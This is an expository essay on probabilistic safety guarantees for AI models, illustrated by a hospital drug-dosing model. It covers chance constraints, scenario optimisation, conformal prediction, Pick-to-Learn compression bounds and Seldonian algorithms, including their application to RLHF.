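A hospital that can't specify one distribution may be able to specify a set of them, written 𝒫. An ambiguous or distributionally robust chance constraint requires the failure rate to be within the tolerance for every distribution in the set:

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε for every distribution P of W in 𝒫

The required margin depends heavily on the set. With the tolerance still at 5%:

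| What the hospital assumes about the error | Margin needed |
|---|---|
| It is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 mg. | 3.3 mg |
| It is normal, with a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 mg and a standard deviation between 1.5 and 2.5 mg. | 4.6 mg |
| It has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 mg, but may have any shape. | 8.7 mg |

The last figure comes from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how much probability can lie far above the mean. In the worst case, the model's unadjusted dose is about half a milligram too low for 95% of patients and 8.7 mg too high for the other 5%. A gene variant that makes one patient in twenty very sensitive to the drug could produce a similar pattern of errors.

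The guarantee holds only if the true distribution is in 𝒫, and solving the optimisation problem can't establish whether it is. Thomas and colleagues observe that most robust methods perform poorly unless the user can define a small set that contains the true environment with high probability. As with "safe with 99% probability", that probability must describe either the method that produced the set or someone's confidence that the set contains the true environment.

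If the hospital builds the set from data, the probability can be a confidence level. Suppose it knows that the errors are normal with mean 0, and a sample of 200 patients has a standard deviation of 2 mg. A standard calculation gives an upper limit of 2.18 mg on the true standard deviation at 95% confidence. A margin of 3.6 mg covers every standard deviation up to that limit, so the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The sample does not justify the assumption that the errors are normal, and it is weak evidence about next year's patients. Pharmacologists might defend those assumptions from what they know about how the body processes the drug, but then the guarantee depends partly on their judgement. Larger sets are easier to defend, but they make the treatment less effective. Another option is to solve the problem directly from samples, without defining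 a set.

### Adding an optimiser to a model's output

*A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, intended for any field, that applies a chance constraint to each output of an AI model instead of to the whole model. For the dose model, it would work roughly as follows. The model proposes several doses for a patient, and a second model, the safety classifier, labels each one as safe or unsafe. An optimiser then picks the most effective dose whose probability of harm is within the hospital's tolerance. If there is none, the system takes a default action, such as referring the patient to a specialist.

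The probability of harm comes from Bayes' rule, which combines two ingredients. The first is the classifier's record on test cases whose true status is known. Suppose it labels 2% of the harmful doses and 90% of the safe ones as safe. The second is a prior, the probability that a proposed dose is harmful before the classifier has examined it, and the user supplies this number. If the prior is 10%, the probability that a dose labelled safe is actually harmful is

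(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.25%

With a prior of 30%, the result is 0.94%. A hospital with a tolerance of 0.5% would approve the dose in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the test data are the same. The calculated probability is a real failure rate only if the prior matches the actual share of harmful doses among those the model proposes. Otherwise, it is at best the hospital's opinion. The probability is also an average over all doses with the same label, so it may be wrong for particular kinds of patients.

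Another problem is that the method uses the same test cases to train the classifier and to measure its error rates. Kim and colleagues compensate by counting cautiously. If a shift of up to ξ in the classifier's internal score could change a test case's label, they count that case in whichever way makes harm look more probable. They prove that the true error rates then lie within the cautious estimates, provided that two main conditions hold. First, the test cases must be representative, meaning that for any group of them, closely similar cases are at least as common in use as the group is in the test data. Second, the classifier must be smooth enough that similar inputs receive scores within ξ of each other. The proof also requires finitely many possible states and classifier outputs.

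Kim and colleagues show that a large enough random sample will satisfy the first condition if the possible inputs form one connected region. But a hospital can't check this condition directly, because it depends on the unknown distribution. Their bound on the number of test cases needed also grows very quickly with the number of measurements in each input. If a patient's record contains ten numbers, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the bound by 2^20, or about a million, although fewer cases may be enough in practice. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that in practice, including in their own experiments, ξ may be smaller than the proof requires. The theoretical guarantee therefore may not apply to their experimental results.

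In a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, the method had 3 collisions in 10 million actions. A standard method for training agents under safety constraints had between 1,000 and 3,000 at the same level of performance. This is good evidence of a low collision rate in that simulator, whether or not the conditions of the proof hold. But the simulator could supply 10 million labelled test cases, half of them unsafe, which no hospital could collect.

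In a second experiment, a small language model wrote 16 candidate replies to each prompt, and the framework chose among them with a tolerance of one in a thousand. Another AI model, which scores how harmful a reply is, labelled the test data. The tolerance therefore limited how often the scoring model would reject the chosen reply, and a harmful reply that it wrongly approved counted as safe.

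## Chance constraints on solutions learned from samples

The hospital could calculate a margin of 3.3 mg only because it knew the distribution of the model's errors. In practice it has a sample of past patients. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, studied what happens when a planner uses such a sample in place of the distribution, a method now called the scenario approach. The planner draws m cases at random, w₁ to w_m, and looks for the best solution that causes no harm in any of them:

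minimise f(θ) over all θ in Θ, subject to g(θ, wᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, 2, …, m

This problem contains no probabilities, so the planner does not need to know the distribution. Calafiore and Campi showed that with enough samples, the solution will also be safe in all but a small share of the cases the planner did not draw.

The solution θ now depends on which patients the hospital samples, and so does its failure rate p(θ). Before the hospital draws its sample, p(θ) is a random variable, so a guarantee needs a confidence level as well as a tolerance, even though nobody has run a test.

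### A margin set by 59 patients

Suppose the hospital measures the dose model's error (the calculated dose minus the safe limit) for 59 randomly chosen patients and sets the margin to the largest error. This is the smallest margin that would have protected all 59 patients, so it solves the scenario problem with one decision variable.

If the sample includes even one of the 5% of all the hospital's patients with the largest errors, the margin is large enough that at most 5% of patients remain unprotected. The failure rate exceeds 5% only if the sample misses this group entirely, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 5%.

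The average failure rate over samples is much lower, at 1/60, or about 1.7%. If the hospital draws a 60th patient, each of the 60 is equally likely to have the largest error, and the margin is too small for the new patient only if her error is the largest.

Neither calculation depends on the shape of the distribution, but the hospital needs a larger margin as a result. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 mg, the largest of 59 will be about 4.6 mg on average, whereas 3.3 mg would be enough if the hospital knew the distribution.

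### Support constraints and the theorem

Only one of the 59 patients determines the margin, so the hospital could delete any of the other 58 without changing it. A sampled case is called a support constraint if deleting it would change the solution. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes that in convex problems the solution only just satisfies every support constraint, but a case it only just satisfies need not be a support constraint. For example, if two patients tied for the largest error, the margin would only just protect both, but deleting either one alone would not change it.

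Suppose the hospital now calculates each patient's margin by adding ten terms, such as a constant, a coefficient times the patient's age and another times a measure of kidney function. The decision variables are the ten coefficients, which the hospital chooses to make the average margin as small as possible while protecting everyone in the sample. This problem is convex, and *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) states that the solution to a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. With two variables, for example, the best point usually lies at a corner where two constraints meet, and removing the others would not move it.

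In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, established how the failure rate varies from sample to sample. For a convex problem with d decision variables that always has a unique solution,

Pr(p(θ) > ε) ≤ Σ C(m, i) × ε^i × (1 − ε)^(m−i), summing over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

The probability on the left is over draws of the m samples. The two sides are equal if the problem is fully supported, meaning it always has exactly d support constraints. The bound therefore cannot be improved without further assumptions about the problem.

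*Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) explains where this formula comes from. The argument starts with a fully supported problem solved for m patients, after which one more patient is drawn. Adding her to the sample would change the solution exactly when that solution would harm her, so she is a support constraint in those cases and only those. The enlarged sample of m + 1 patients has d support constraints, and each patient is equally likely to have been drawn last. The probability of harm to the new patient, which is the average failure rate, is therefore d/(m + 1).

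The same reasoning works for a group of M new patients. The old solution is safe for all of them exactly when the d support constraints of the combined sample all come from the original m patients. The probability of this is C(m, d) / C(m + M, d). This probability is also the average of (1 − p)^M, and its values for all M determine the distribution of the failure rate p. That distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between zero and one, with parameters d and m − d + 1.

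The sum in the theorem is the probability that such a quantity exceeds ε. A simple case shows why the sum is binomial. Suppose the hospital sets a single margin equal to the d-th largest error in the sample. The failure rate exceeds ε exactly when fewer than d of the sampled patients are among the fraction ε of the population with the largest errors, so the sum adds the probabilities that the sample contains 0, 1, …, d − 1 such patients. The failure rate has the same distribution in every fully supported problem with d variables, regardless of the problem's geometry or the distribution of patients.

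Many problems have fewer than d support constraints. Picallo and Dörfler give an example with 100 variables and only one support constraint. Counting the support constraints after solving and using that number in the formula in place of d can give the wrong answer. Calafiore's counterexample corresponds to the hospital with two drugs. Suppose the hospital sets each drug's margin to the largest error among 20 patients, and errors for the two drugs are independent. Usually two different patients determine the margins, but one time in 20 the same patient determines both, leaving a single support constraint. The formula for one support constraint gives an average failure rate of 4.8%. The actual average in those samples is 9.3%, exactly the same as in the others, because the errors are no larger when one patient happens to have the largest error for both drugs. Valid bounds based on the observed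 number exist, but they have to account for its dependence on the sample.

### The price of choosing with the data

Suppose the hospital chooses its ten coefficients using 1,000 patients, with a tolerance of 2%. By the theorem, the probability that the failure rate exceeds 2% is at most δ, which is about 0.5%. If the hospital had instead fixed the coefficients in advance and then found that they protected all 1,000 patients, δ would be 0.98^1000, or about 2 in a billion. Both solutions protect all 1,000 patients, but δ is nearly three million times larger for the one chosen using the data.

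The hospital chose the coefficients because they protected all 1,000 patients, so a failure among those patients was impossible. The perfect record is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be for coefficients fixed beforehand.

The theorem's formula is the same as Clopper and Pearson's for a fixed system, with d − 1 in place of the number of failures. A solution with ten variables and no failures on its own sample gets the same upper limit as a fixed system that failed nine of its tests. With 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, that limit is about 1.6%, compared with 0.3% for a fixed system that never failed. For a solution with one variable, d − 1 is zero, so the 59-patient margin gets the same limit as a fixed margin that protects all 59 test patients.

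The effect is smaller when measured by the number of patients needed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, the hospital needs 59 patients for one variable, 311 for ten, and about 2,330 for a hundred.

Using all the samples to choose the solution can still give a lower limit than holding some back for a test. Suppose the hospital uses 500 patients to choose the ten coefficients and keeps the other 500 for a test. If the problem is fully supported, the average failure rate after the first step is 10/501, or about 2%, so the hospital should expect around ten failures in the test, which would give an upper limit of 3.4%. If the hospital instead uses all 1,000 patients to choose the coefficients, it gets a limit of 1.6% without a test, and probably a better solution.

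A single patient with an unusual reaction can force the margin up for everyone, so the hospital may want to leave a few patients out. Campi and Garatti later extended their theorem to cover this. According to Picallo and Dörfler, if the planner discards R samples and the final solution fails on all of them, the sum in the formula runs up to R + d − 1 and δ is multiplied by C(R + d − 1, R). For ten variables and five discarded patients, this factor is 2,002. With 1,000 patients, the hospital then has no guarantee at a tolerance of 2%, although δ is still about 0.3% at a tolerance of 4%. The factor is large because the planner may search through all the sets of patients it could discard. When the hospital is setting a single margin, d is one and the factor equals one, so discarding the largest errors weakens the guarantee much less.

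### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction arrives at the same margin from a different direction. It treats the dose that the model calculates as a prediction of the patient's safe limit, and asks how far below the prediction the true limit might be. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe in four steps:

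1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. For each of the m patients in the other part, called the calibration set, calculate a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. For the dose model, the score is the error.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), counting from the smallest and rounding up, where α is the error rate that the user will accept.
4. For a new patient, include every value whose score would be no larger than this.

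With 59 calibration patients and α = 5%, the position is 0.95 × 60 = 57, so the margin is the third-largest error. A new patient's error exceeds this margin with probability 3/60, or exactly 5%, if there are no ties. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this holds for any distribution of patients and even for a very bad model, although a bad model will need a large margin.

The result is called marginal coverage, and the 5% is an average over both new patients and calibration sets. This average would be the right figure for a manufacturer that sold the model to thousands of similar hospitals, each of which set its own margin using 59 of its own patients. About 5% of all their patients would then receive a harmful dose. A single hospital has only one calibration set and will use the same margin for every patient, so it needs to know the failure rate conditional on that set.

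*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that choosing the margin is a scenario problem with one variable, in which the planner discards the r largest scores and takes the smallest margin that covers the rest. With m calibration scores, the failure rate given the calibration set therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and m − r, and its average is (r + 1)/(m + 1). For the hospital, r is 2 and the distribution is Beta(3, 57). The failure rate exceeds 5% for 43% of calibration sets and 10% for about one set in 20.

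| The margin equals | Average failure rate | Share of calibration sets for which the failure rate exceeds 5% | Average margin if errors are normal with standard deviation 2 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest of 59 errors | 1.7% | 5% | 4.6 mg |
| The third largest of 59 | 5% | 43% | 3.4 mg |
| The 50th largest of 1,000 | 5% | 48% | 3.3 mg |
| The 39th largest of 1,000 | 3.9% | 4% | 3.5 mg |

More calibration data makes the failure rate vary less between calibration sets but does not make it less likely to exceed 5%. With 1,000 patients and the standard rule, the rate is still above 5% for almost half of the sets, but it is at most 6.2% for 95% of them. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit can use the 39th-largest error instead of the 50th. This would add only about 0.2 mg to the margin, so with 1,000 patients there is little reason to accept only the marginal guarantee.

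The calculation is much older than either theory. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, trace this kind of two-number guarantee to Samuel Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance limits. They also quote a simpler rule, based on a bound by Vladimir Vovk, that reduces α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) and otherwise leaves the procedure unchanged. For 1,000 patients, this rule selects the 11th-largest error. The guarantee is valid, but the Beta distribution shows that a smaller margin would suffice.

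O'Sullivan and colleagues also work in the other direction, using conformal prediction to derive the average failure rate of d/(m + 1) for any fully supported convex problem. Their score is the value of the constraint g at the scenario solution. Both theories use the fact that a new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old and new cases together.

Other versions of conformal prediction avoid setting data aside, and for some of them the marginal guarantee can be seriously misleading. Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every possible value of the new patient's limit. The jackknife+ retrains it with each patient left out in turn. Bian and Barber prove that, without further assumptions, neither method rules out an extreme case in which the margin protects almost nobody for a fraction α of datasets and almost everybody for the rest. In that case, with α at 5%,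 one hospital in 20 would harm nearly all its patients, but the average failure rate across hospitals would still be 5%.

The training algorithms in these proofs are artificial, and a method whose predictions barely change when one patient is removed is unlikely to behave like this. But Bian and Barber found highly variable coverage in experiments with unstable methods. They also prove a guarantee for a related method called CV+, which divides the data into a few large groups and leaves out one group at a time. This guarantee holds for most datasets, but with a limit of roughly 2α instead of α.

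### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

Conformal prediction can add a margin to any trained network, because the network is fixed before calibration, which sets only the margin. Campi and Garatti's theorem does not cover the network's training.

One obstacle is the number of parameters. Even if the theorem applied, the bound on the average failure rate would be d/(m + 1), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of patients. A small network with 10,000 parameters would need about 200,000 patients to bring the bound down to 5%, and large networks have far more parameters.

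The more basic obstacle is that training a network is not a convex problem, so d does not limit the number of support constraints. If a network memorised a safe dose for each of its 1,000 training patients, deleting any patient would change it, so all 1,000 would be support constraints. Even without memorisation, ordinary training adjusts the parameters a little in response to every record and usually stops before it finds the best solution, so removing any one record would also change the final parameters slightly.

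### Building a model from a few of the samples

Calafiore's argument for the formula requires a small set of samples that determines the solution, and a guarantee that deleting other samples would leave that set unchanged. It does not use convexity. Sample compression theory, which began with Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, studies learning methods whose output can be reconstructed from a subset of the data. For example, if a model built from 50 of 1,000 patients is safe for the other 950, those 950 serve as something like a test.

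The patients the method did not keep are not a proper test because its choice of which 50 to keep depended on them. To account for this, the strongest bounds require a property called preference, or stability. In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) define a method as having this property if, whenever it keeps the subset T from a dataset D, it also keeps T from any dataset that contains T and is contained in D.

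Ordinary neural network training does not compress its data, and *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) reports that until recently no compression scheme existed for deep networks. Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm introduced in 2024, supplies one by controlling which data the training method receives. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, explain how it works. Applied to the dose model, the steps would be:

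1. Start with an initial model and an empty list of patients.
2. Run the current model on every patient who is not on the list. If it recommends a safe dose for all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the patient with the largest overdose to the list.
4. Train the model on the patients on the list, and return to step 2.

The final list is the compressed dataset. Preference holds because the algorithm always picks the worst remaining case, so deleting a patient it never picked would not change its choices. The loop can use any training method, including the usual ones for neural networks.

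If the list contains k of the m patients, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence 1 − δ is the value of ε that solves

C(m, k) × (1 − ε)^(m−k) = (δ/m) × Σ C(j, k) × (1 − ε)^(j−k), summing over j = k, k + 1, …, m − 1

The user does not have to fix k in advance or know anything about the distribution of patients. With 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the limits compare as follows:

| How the hospital obtained the system | Upper limit on its failure rate |
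|---|---|
| It was fixed in advance and protected all 1,000 patients | 0.3% |
| Scenario solution of a convex problem with 10 variables | 1.6% |
| Pick-to-Learn, with 10 patients on the final list | 2.2% |
| Pick-to-Learn, with 50 patients on the final list | 7.3% |
| Pick-to-Learn, with 100 patients on the final list | 13% |

The limit depends on how many examples the model needs before it handles the rest correctly. That number depends on the problem and on how good the initial model is. The number of parameters in the network does not appear in the formula, so a network with a million parameters gets the same limit as one with a hundred if both need examples from 50 patients.

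The algorithm was at first limited to models that make no errors outside the list. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes this restriction, which for a classifier means training until the model gives the right label a probability above one half on every remaining example. Paccagnan and colleagues removed the restriction. In their extended version, the user can stop at any point, count the patients outside the list for whom the model still fails, and add that number to k. A harmful dose outside the list therefore raises the limit by as much as adding another patient to the list. The user can also compute the limit at every possible list length and choose the model with the best one, by using δ/m in place of δ for each. Even with 1,000 patients, this raises the limit only modestly, because the limit depends logarithmically on δ.

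The repeated training takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Paccagnan and colleagues suggest starting each round from the previous network and adding several examples at a time. Training this way is manageable for a small dose model but would be very demanding for a large language model.

### How tight the bounds are

These upper limits are much lower than older ones. Calafiore quotes a general bound for stable compression as a fallback for methods that do not meet the stricter conditions of the exact theory. For a model that is built from ten of 1,000 patients and makes no errors on the sample, that bound gives an upper limit of 81%, while the Pick-to-Learn formula gives 2.2%.

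Paccagnan and Tirlea proved in September 2026 that the formula cannot be improved if preference is the only assumption. For any sample size and any δ, they construct a compression method that exceeds the limit with a probability as close to δ as desired. Their method sorts random numbers between zero and one and keeps the smallest ones that fall below a series of thresholds, so it does not resemble a neural network. A bound can be tight in this sense and still far above the true failure rate of a particular model. Lowering the limit would require proving something more about how the network learns.

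*Learning by Compression* (Garatti and Campi, 2026) proves that the failure rate is at most k/m plus a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the dataset grows, where k again includes any errors outside the list. The margin in the earlier formula shrinks slightly more slowly. For a fixed system, the margin above the observed failure rate also shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so learning from the data does not slow the rate at which more data improves the estimate. Garatti and Campi also prove that any valid limit of this kind with confidence above 50% must include the k/m term. Because the result concerns how fast the margin shrinks, it does not give the hospital a better number for its 1,000 patients.

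The confidence level for all these limits applies across every run of the procedure, whatever the length of the final list. It may not hold among only the runs that end with 50 patients on the list. Calafiore proves that no useful guarantee for runs ending with a given list length can hold for every distribution and every compression method. His proof constructs a method that is usually safe but has a failure rate as close to 100% as desired whenever it reports a list of a particular length.

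*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes Pick-to-Learn as very effective at producing tight bounds for deep learning, citing two studies from 2025. Paccagnan and colleagues report that Pick-to-Learn gave better designs and guarantees than common alternatives in many control problems. Those alternatives include two older families of generalisation bounds, which also let developers train on all their data.

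Bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension limit the failure rate of every system that the training method could have produced, all at once. For neural networks that is such a large class that the limit is often above 100%. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually better. The developers choose a probability distribution 𝒫 over systems before seeing the data, and a second distribution 𝒬 afterwards. In a classic version by David McAllester, with confidence 1 − δ,

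average failure rate under 𝒬 ≤ average observed rate under 𝒬 + √[(KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far 𝒬 has moved from 𝒫. With 1,000 patients and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 6 percentage points even if the developers learned nothing and left 𝒬 equal to 𝒫, and 17 points if the divergence is 50. Some newer versions are tighter, but the hospital has a more basic problem because the bound covers an average over systems drawn from 𝒬. It would apply directly to a hospital that drew a new model for every patient. Paccagnan and colleagues note that versions for a single system exist, but these add further error terms.

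### When to keep a fresh test set

The remaining option is to train the network by any method and then test it on patients whose data the developers never used. The limits for a fixed system then apply in full, but the data from those patients cannot be used for training. Paccagnan and colleagues show this trade-off in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the classifier made more errors with less training data and the bound became looser with less test data.

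The choice depends mainly on the tolerance. Suppose the hospital has 4,000 records, sets aside 1,000 of them for a test and finds no failures. Its upper limit at 95% confidence is then 0.3%. To match that with all 4,000 records, Pick-to-Learn would have to build the model from no more than three patients, since a list of four gives 0.31%. This is implausible unless the hospital starts with a model that was trained on other data and is nearly good enough. For a tolerance of a few per cent and a small dataset, Pick-to-Learn can be the better choice because every record contributes to training. For harm that must be rare, the k/m term is too large, and the hospital needs to test the model on fresh patients.

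## Randomness over training: guarantees about the procedure

Developers can build the test on fresh patients into the training procedure, so that the procedure releases a model only if it passes. They can then promise, before they have a model, that the procedure will rarely release an unsafe one. Thomas and colleagues built their framework around this promise, which is why they distinguish a model's failure rate across patients from the probability, across possible training datasets, that the procedure returns a model with a high failure rate. That probability depends on how the training data vary because each dataset may lead to a different model.

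A training procedure that is less likely to return an unsafe model can still cause more harm on average. Suppose a model counts as unsafe if it harms more than 1% of patients. One procedure always produces models that harm 0.9% of patients, so it never returns an unsafe model. Another produces harmless models in 94% of its runs and models that harm 2% of patients in the other 6%. The second procedure returns an unsafe model in 6% of runs, but its models harm only 0.12% of patients on average, compared with 0.9% for the first.

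### A constraint on the procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when a solution is unacceptable. For the dose model, g(θ) is p(θ) − ε, so the constraint requires a(D) to be in the safe set S with probability at least 1 − δ. The zero-or-one argument does not apply because a(D) is random, whereas θ was fixed. Thomas and colleagues stress that D is the only source of randomness. With δ = 0.05, if someone drew many complete training sets and ran the procedure on each, at most about 5% of the resulting models would be unsafe.

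The constraint therefore restricts the procedure a but does not determine which θ it returns. The full problem is to find the best-performing procedure that satisfies the constraint. Thomas and colleagues call any procedure that satisfies it a Seldonian algorithm, even if it is not the best one, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They want to shift the work of ensuring safety from an algorithm's users to its designers. A hospital, for example, would supply a definition of harm and a value of δ, but would not need to know any candidate model's failure rate.

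The constraint doesn't limit how bad the unsafe models are. With δ = 5% and ε = 1%, a procedure can satisfy it even if one training run in 20 produces a model that harms every patient. Before training, a patient who will be treated by the resulting model could therefore face a probability of harm as high as δ + (1 − δ)ε, which is 5.95%.

### Splitting the data and testing a candidate

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the university where much of this work began, gives a basic version. For the dose model, the steps would be:

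1. Split the patients at random into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂.
2. Use D₁ to train one candidate model, θ_c, that performs well and seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper limit on the candidate's failure rate at confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return θ_c if the limit is no higher than ε. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Step 3 is the held-out test of a fixed system, because D₂ was not used to choose θ_c. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, and returning a safe one cannot violate the constraint. The procedure's guarantee therefore holds whatever happens in step 2.

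The constraint applies to the whole procedure, but this argument uses only the random choice of the safety data, which serve as a test sample. The limit would still be δ if training produced the same candidate every time or a very different one for each seed.

Step 2 determines how often the procedure returns anything. A candidate chosen only for performance will often fail the safety test, so the procedure uses D₁ to predict the test's result and looks for the best candidate that is predicted to pass. These predictions tend to be too optimistic because the candidate was fitted to the same data. The tutorial compensates by doubling the margin of error in the prediction, which it calls a hack. It also gives no theory of how much data each step should get. In its code, UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% of the data to select the candidate and 60% for the safety test, a split it describes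 as arbitrary.

The choice of upper limit in step 3 matters more. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid limit on the average of any quantity with a known range, but it is very cautious. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, the hospital would need about 15,000 patients with no failures, compared with 299 using Clopper and Pearson's method. The tutorial instead uses Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed and sets the limit at

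sample mean + (sample standard deviation / √n) × t

where n is the number of patients in D₂ and t depends on n and δ. Thomas and colleagues call a procedure quasi-Seldonian if it relies on an approximation of this kind. They point out that such methods are common in medical research and need much less data.

The approximation is poor when failures are rare. If none of the safety patients receives a harmful dose, the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, so the limit is zero however few patients there were. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and a candidate's true failure rate is 2%. The candidate will get through 100 patients without a failure 13% of the time, and the t-test will approve it whenever it does, so the chance of wrongly approving it is at least 13%, even if the hospital asked for δ = 5%. For yes-or-no harms, Clopper and Pearson's method avoids this problem.

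### What counts as a failure when nothing is returned

A procedure must be able to return no solution because users can ask for the impossible. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* mentions users who ask for definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy together, and users who demand very high confidence but supply little data. It is less obvious whether a run that ends in "No Solution Found" satisfies the constraint.

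In their 2017 text, Thomas and colleagues give "No Solution Found" a value of g above zero, which marks a solution as unacceptable. They also state that a procedure that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian. These statements conflict, because such a procedure would violate the constraint every time.

The results in the 2019 paper follow the more lenient rule. Thomas and colleagues plot the probability of returning a solution separately from the probability of violating the constraint. In simulations with the invented job applicants, their strict algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, but they recorded no violations at any sample size, so runs that returned nothing did not count as violations. A later application to language models makes this rule explicit by setting g to zero when there is no solution.

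Under the stricter rule, a procedure would have to find a safe model in at least 95% of its runs, which nobody can guarantee without knowing whether safe models exist and how much data is available. The lenient rule is achievable, but a procedure that never returns a model also satisfies it. Thomas and colleagues rely on the performance objective to rule out such useless procedures. Some designers prove more about their procedures. For example, *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents an algorithm for limiting the long-term harm that a classifier does to disadvantaged groups. The paper proves that the algorithm limits the probability of returning an unfair solution and that, under mild assumptions, it will find a fair one if one exists and there is enough data.

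If the procedure returns nothing, the hospital would presumably go back to letting specialists choose the doses. If specialists exceed the safe limit for 3% of patients, that is worse than using a model that fails the test but exceeds the limit for only 1.5%. Counting an empty result as safe is therefore reasonable only if the existing practice is acceptable.

### Grades, insulin and language models

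Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on records of 43,303 university students in Brazil. Each algorithm used nine entrance-exam scores to predict a student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a four-point scale. The constraint required the average prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05 points, with δ = 0.05. The researchers left out one student at a time, trained on all the others and predicted that student's average grade.

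Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 points. Three quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the gap between 0.01 and 0.03 and always returned a solution, but their squared errors were slightly larger. Ordinary regression with a penalty for unequal errors could also reduce the gap, but the result depended on the weight of the penalty. The gap was 0.26 points with a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 points with a weight of 1. The Seldonian versions did not require the user to guess this weight.

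The experiment shows that the method can remove a real disparity without losing much accuracy. It is weak evidence about δ, though, because the constraint concerns what would happen if each run used new students. Any two of the 43,303 training sets had all but one of their students in common, so the runs were nearly identical.

The simulation with job applicants tested this directly by generating 200 new training sets of each size. With a permitted gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned an unfair rule in fewer than 5% of trials. It needed about 10,000 applicants to return a rule in more than half of trials, and the strict version needed about 30 times as many.

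The diabetes experiment also used simulated data. The algorithm started with a rule for calculating insulin before meals and records of days when a simulated patient had followed it. It could propose a new rule, but the constraint required that the new rule not make low blood sugar more common than the initial rule did. A new rule could therefore satisfy the constraint and still cause some dangerous episodes. A similar algorithm without the constraint often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial rule using one to five months of data.

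Zero violations in 200 independent trials give an upper limit of 1.5%, at 95% confidence, on how often the algorithm would return a worse rule in this simulator. But the 200 include trials in which the algorithm kept the initial rule. If it had changed the rule in only 100 of them, the limit on the share of new rules that are worse would be 3%. The 3% limit is more relevant to a patient whose doctor has just been given a new rule.

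Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, calling their method HC-RLHF. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Chittepu and colleagues used people's comparisons of answers to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness. They split the prompts into two sets and used the first to train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average harm score below a threshold. They then used the second set to compute an upper limit on the average harm score, and returned the model only if that limit was below the threshold.

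Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ, though this holds only approximately when the method uses the t-test. They tested it on three small models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 3 billion. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

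"Unsafe" in this guarantee means that the average harm score is above the threshold. Because this is an average and not a failure rate, many very harmless answers could offset a few dangerous ones. The scores also have no natural zero. Chittepu and colleagues train the harm scorer only on which of two answers people judged more harmful, and only the difference between the two scores affects how well it fits those judgements. Adding 10 to every score would fit them equally well, but could make a model fail a test that it had passed. The statistical part of the guarantee is sound, but someone would have to check the scores against actual harm before using the threshold to judge users' safety.

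### What the guarantee says about a released model

Suppose that a hospital uses a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 5%. Because safe models are hard to find, 90% of the candidates are unsafe. An unsafe candidate passes the safety test 5% of the time, and a safe one passes 50% of the time. In 1,000 runs, the hospital should expect:

| | Unsafe candidates | Safe candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 45 | 50 | 95 |
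| No Solution Found | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The procedure returns an unsafe model in 4.5% of runs, so its guarantee holds. But about 47% of the models it returns (45 of 95) are unsafe. A hospital that receives one and knows these figures should consider it almost as likely to be unsafe as safe.

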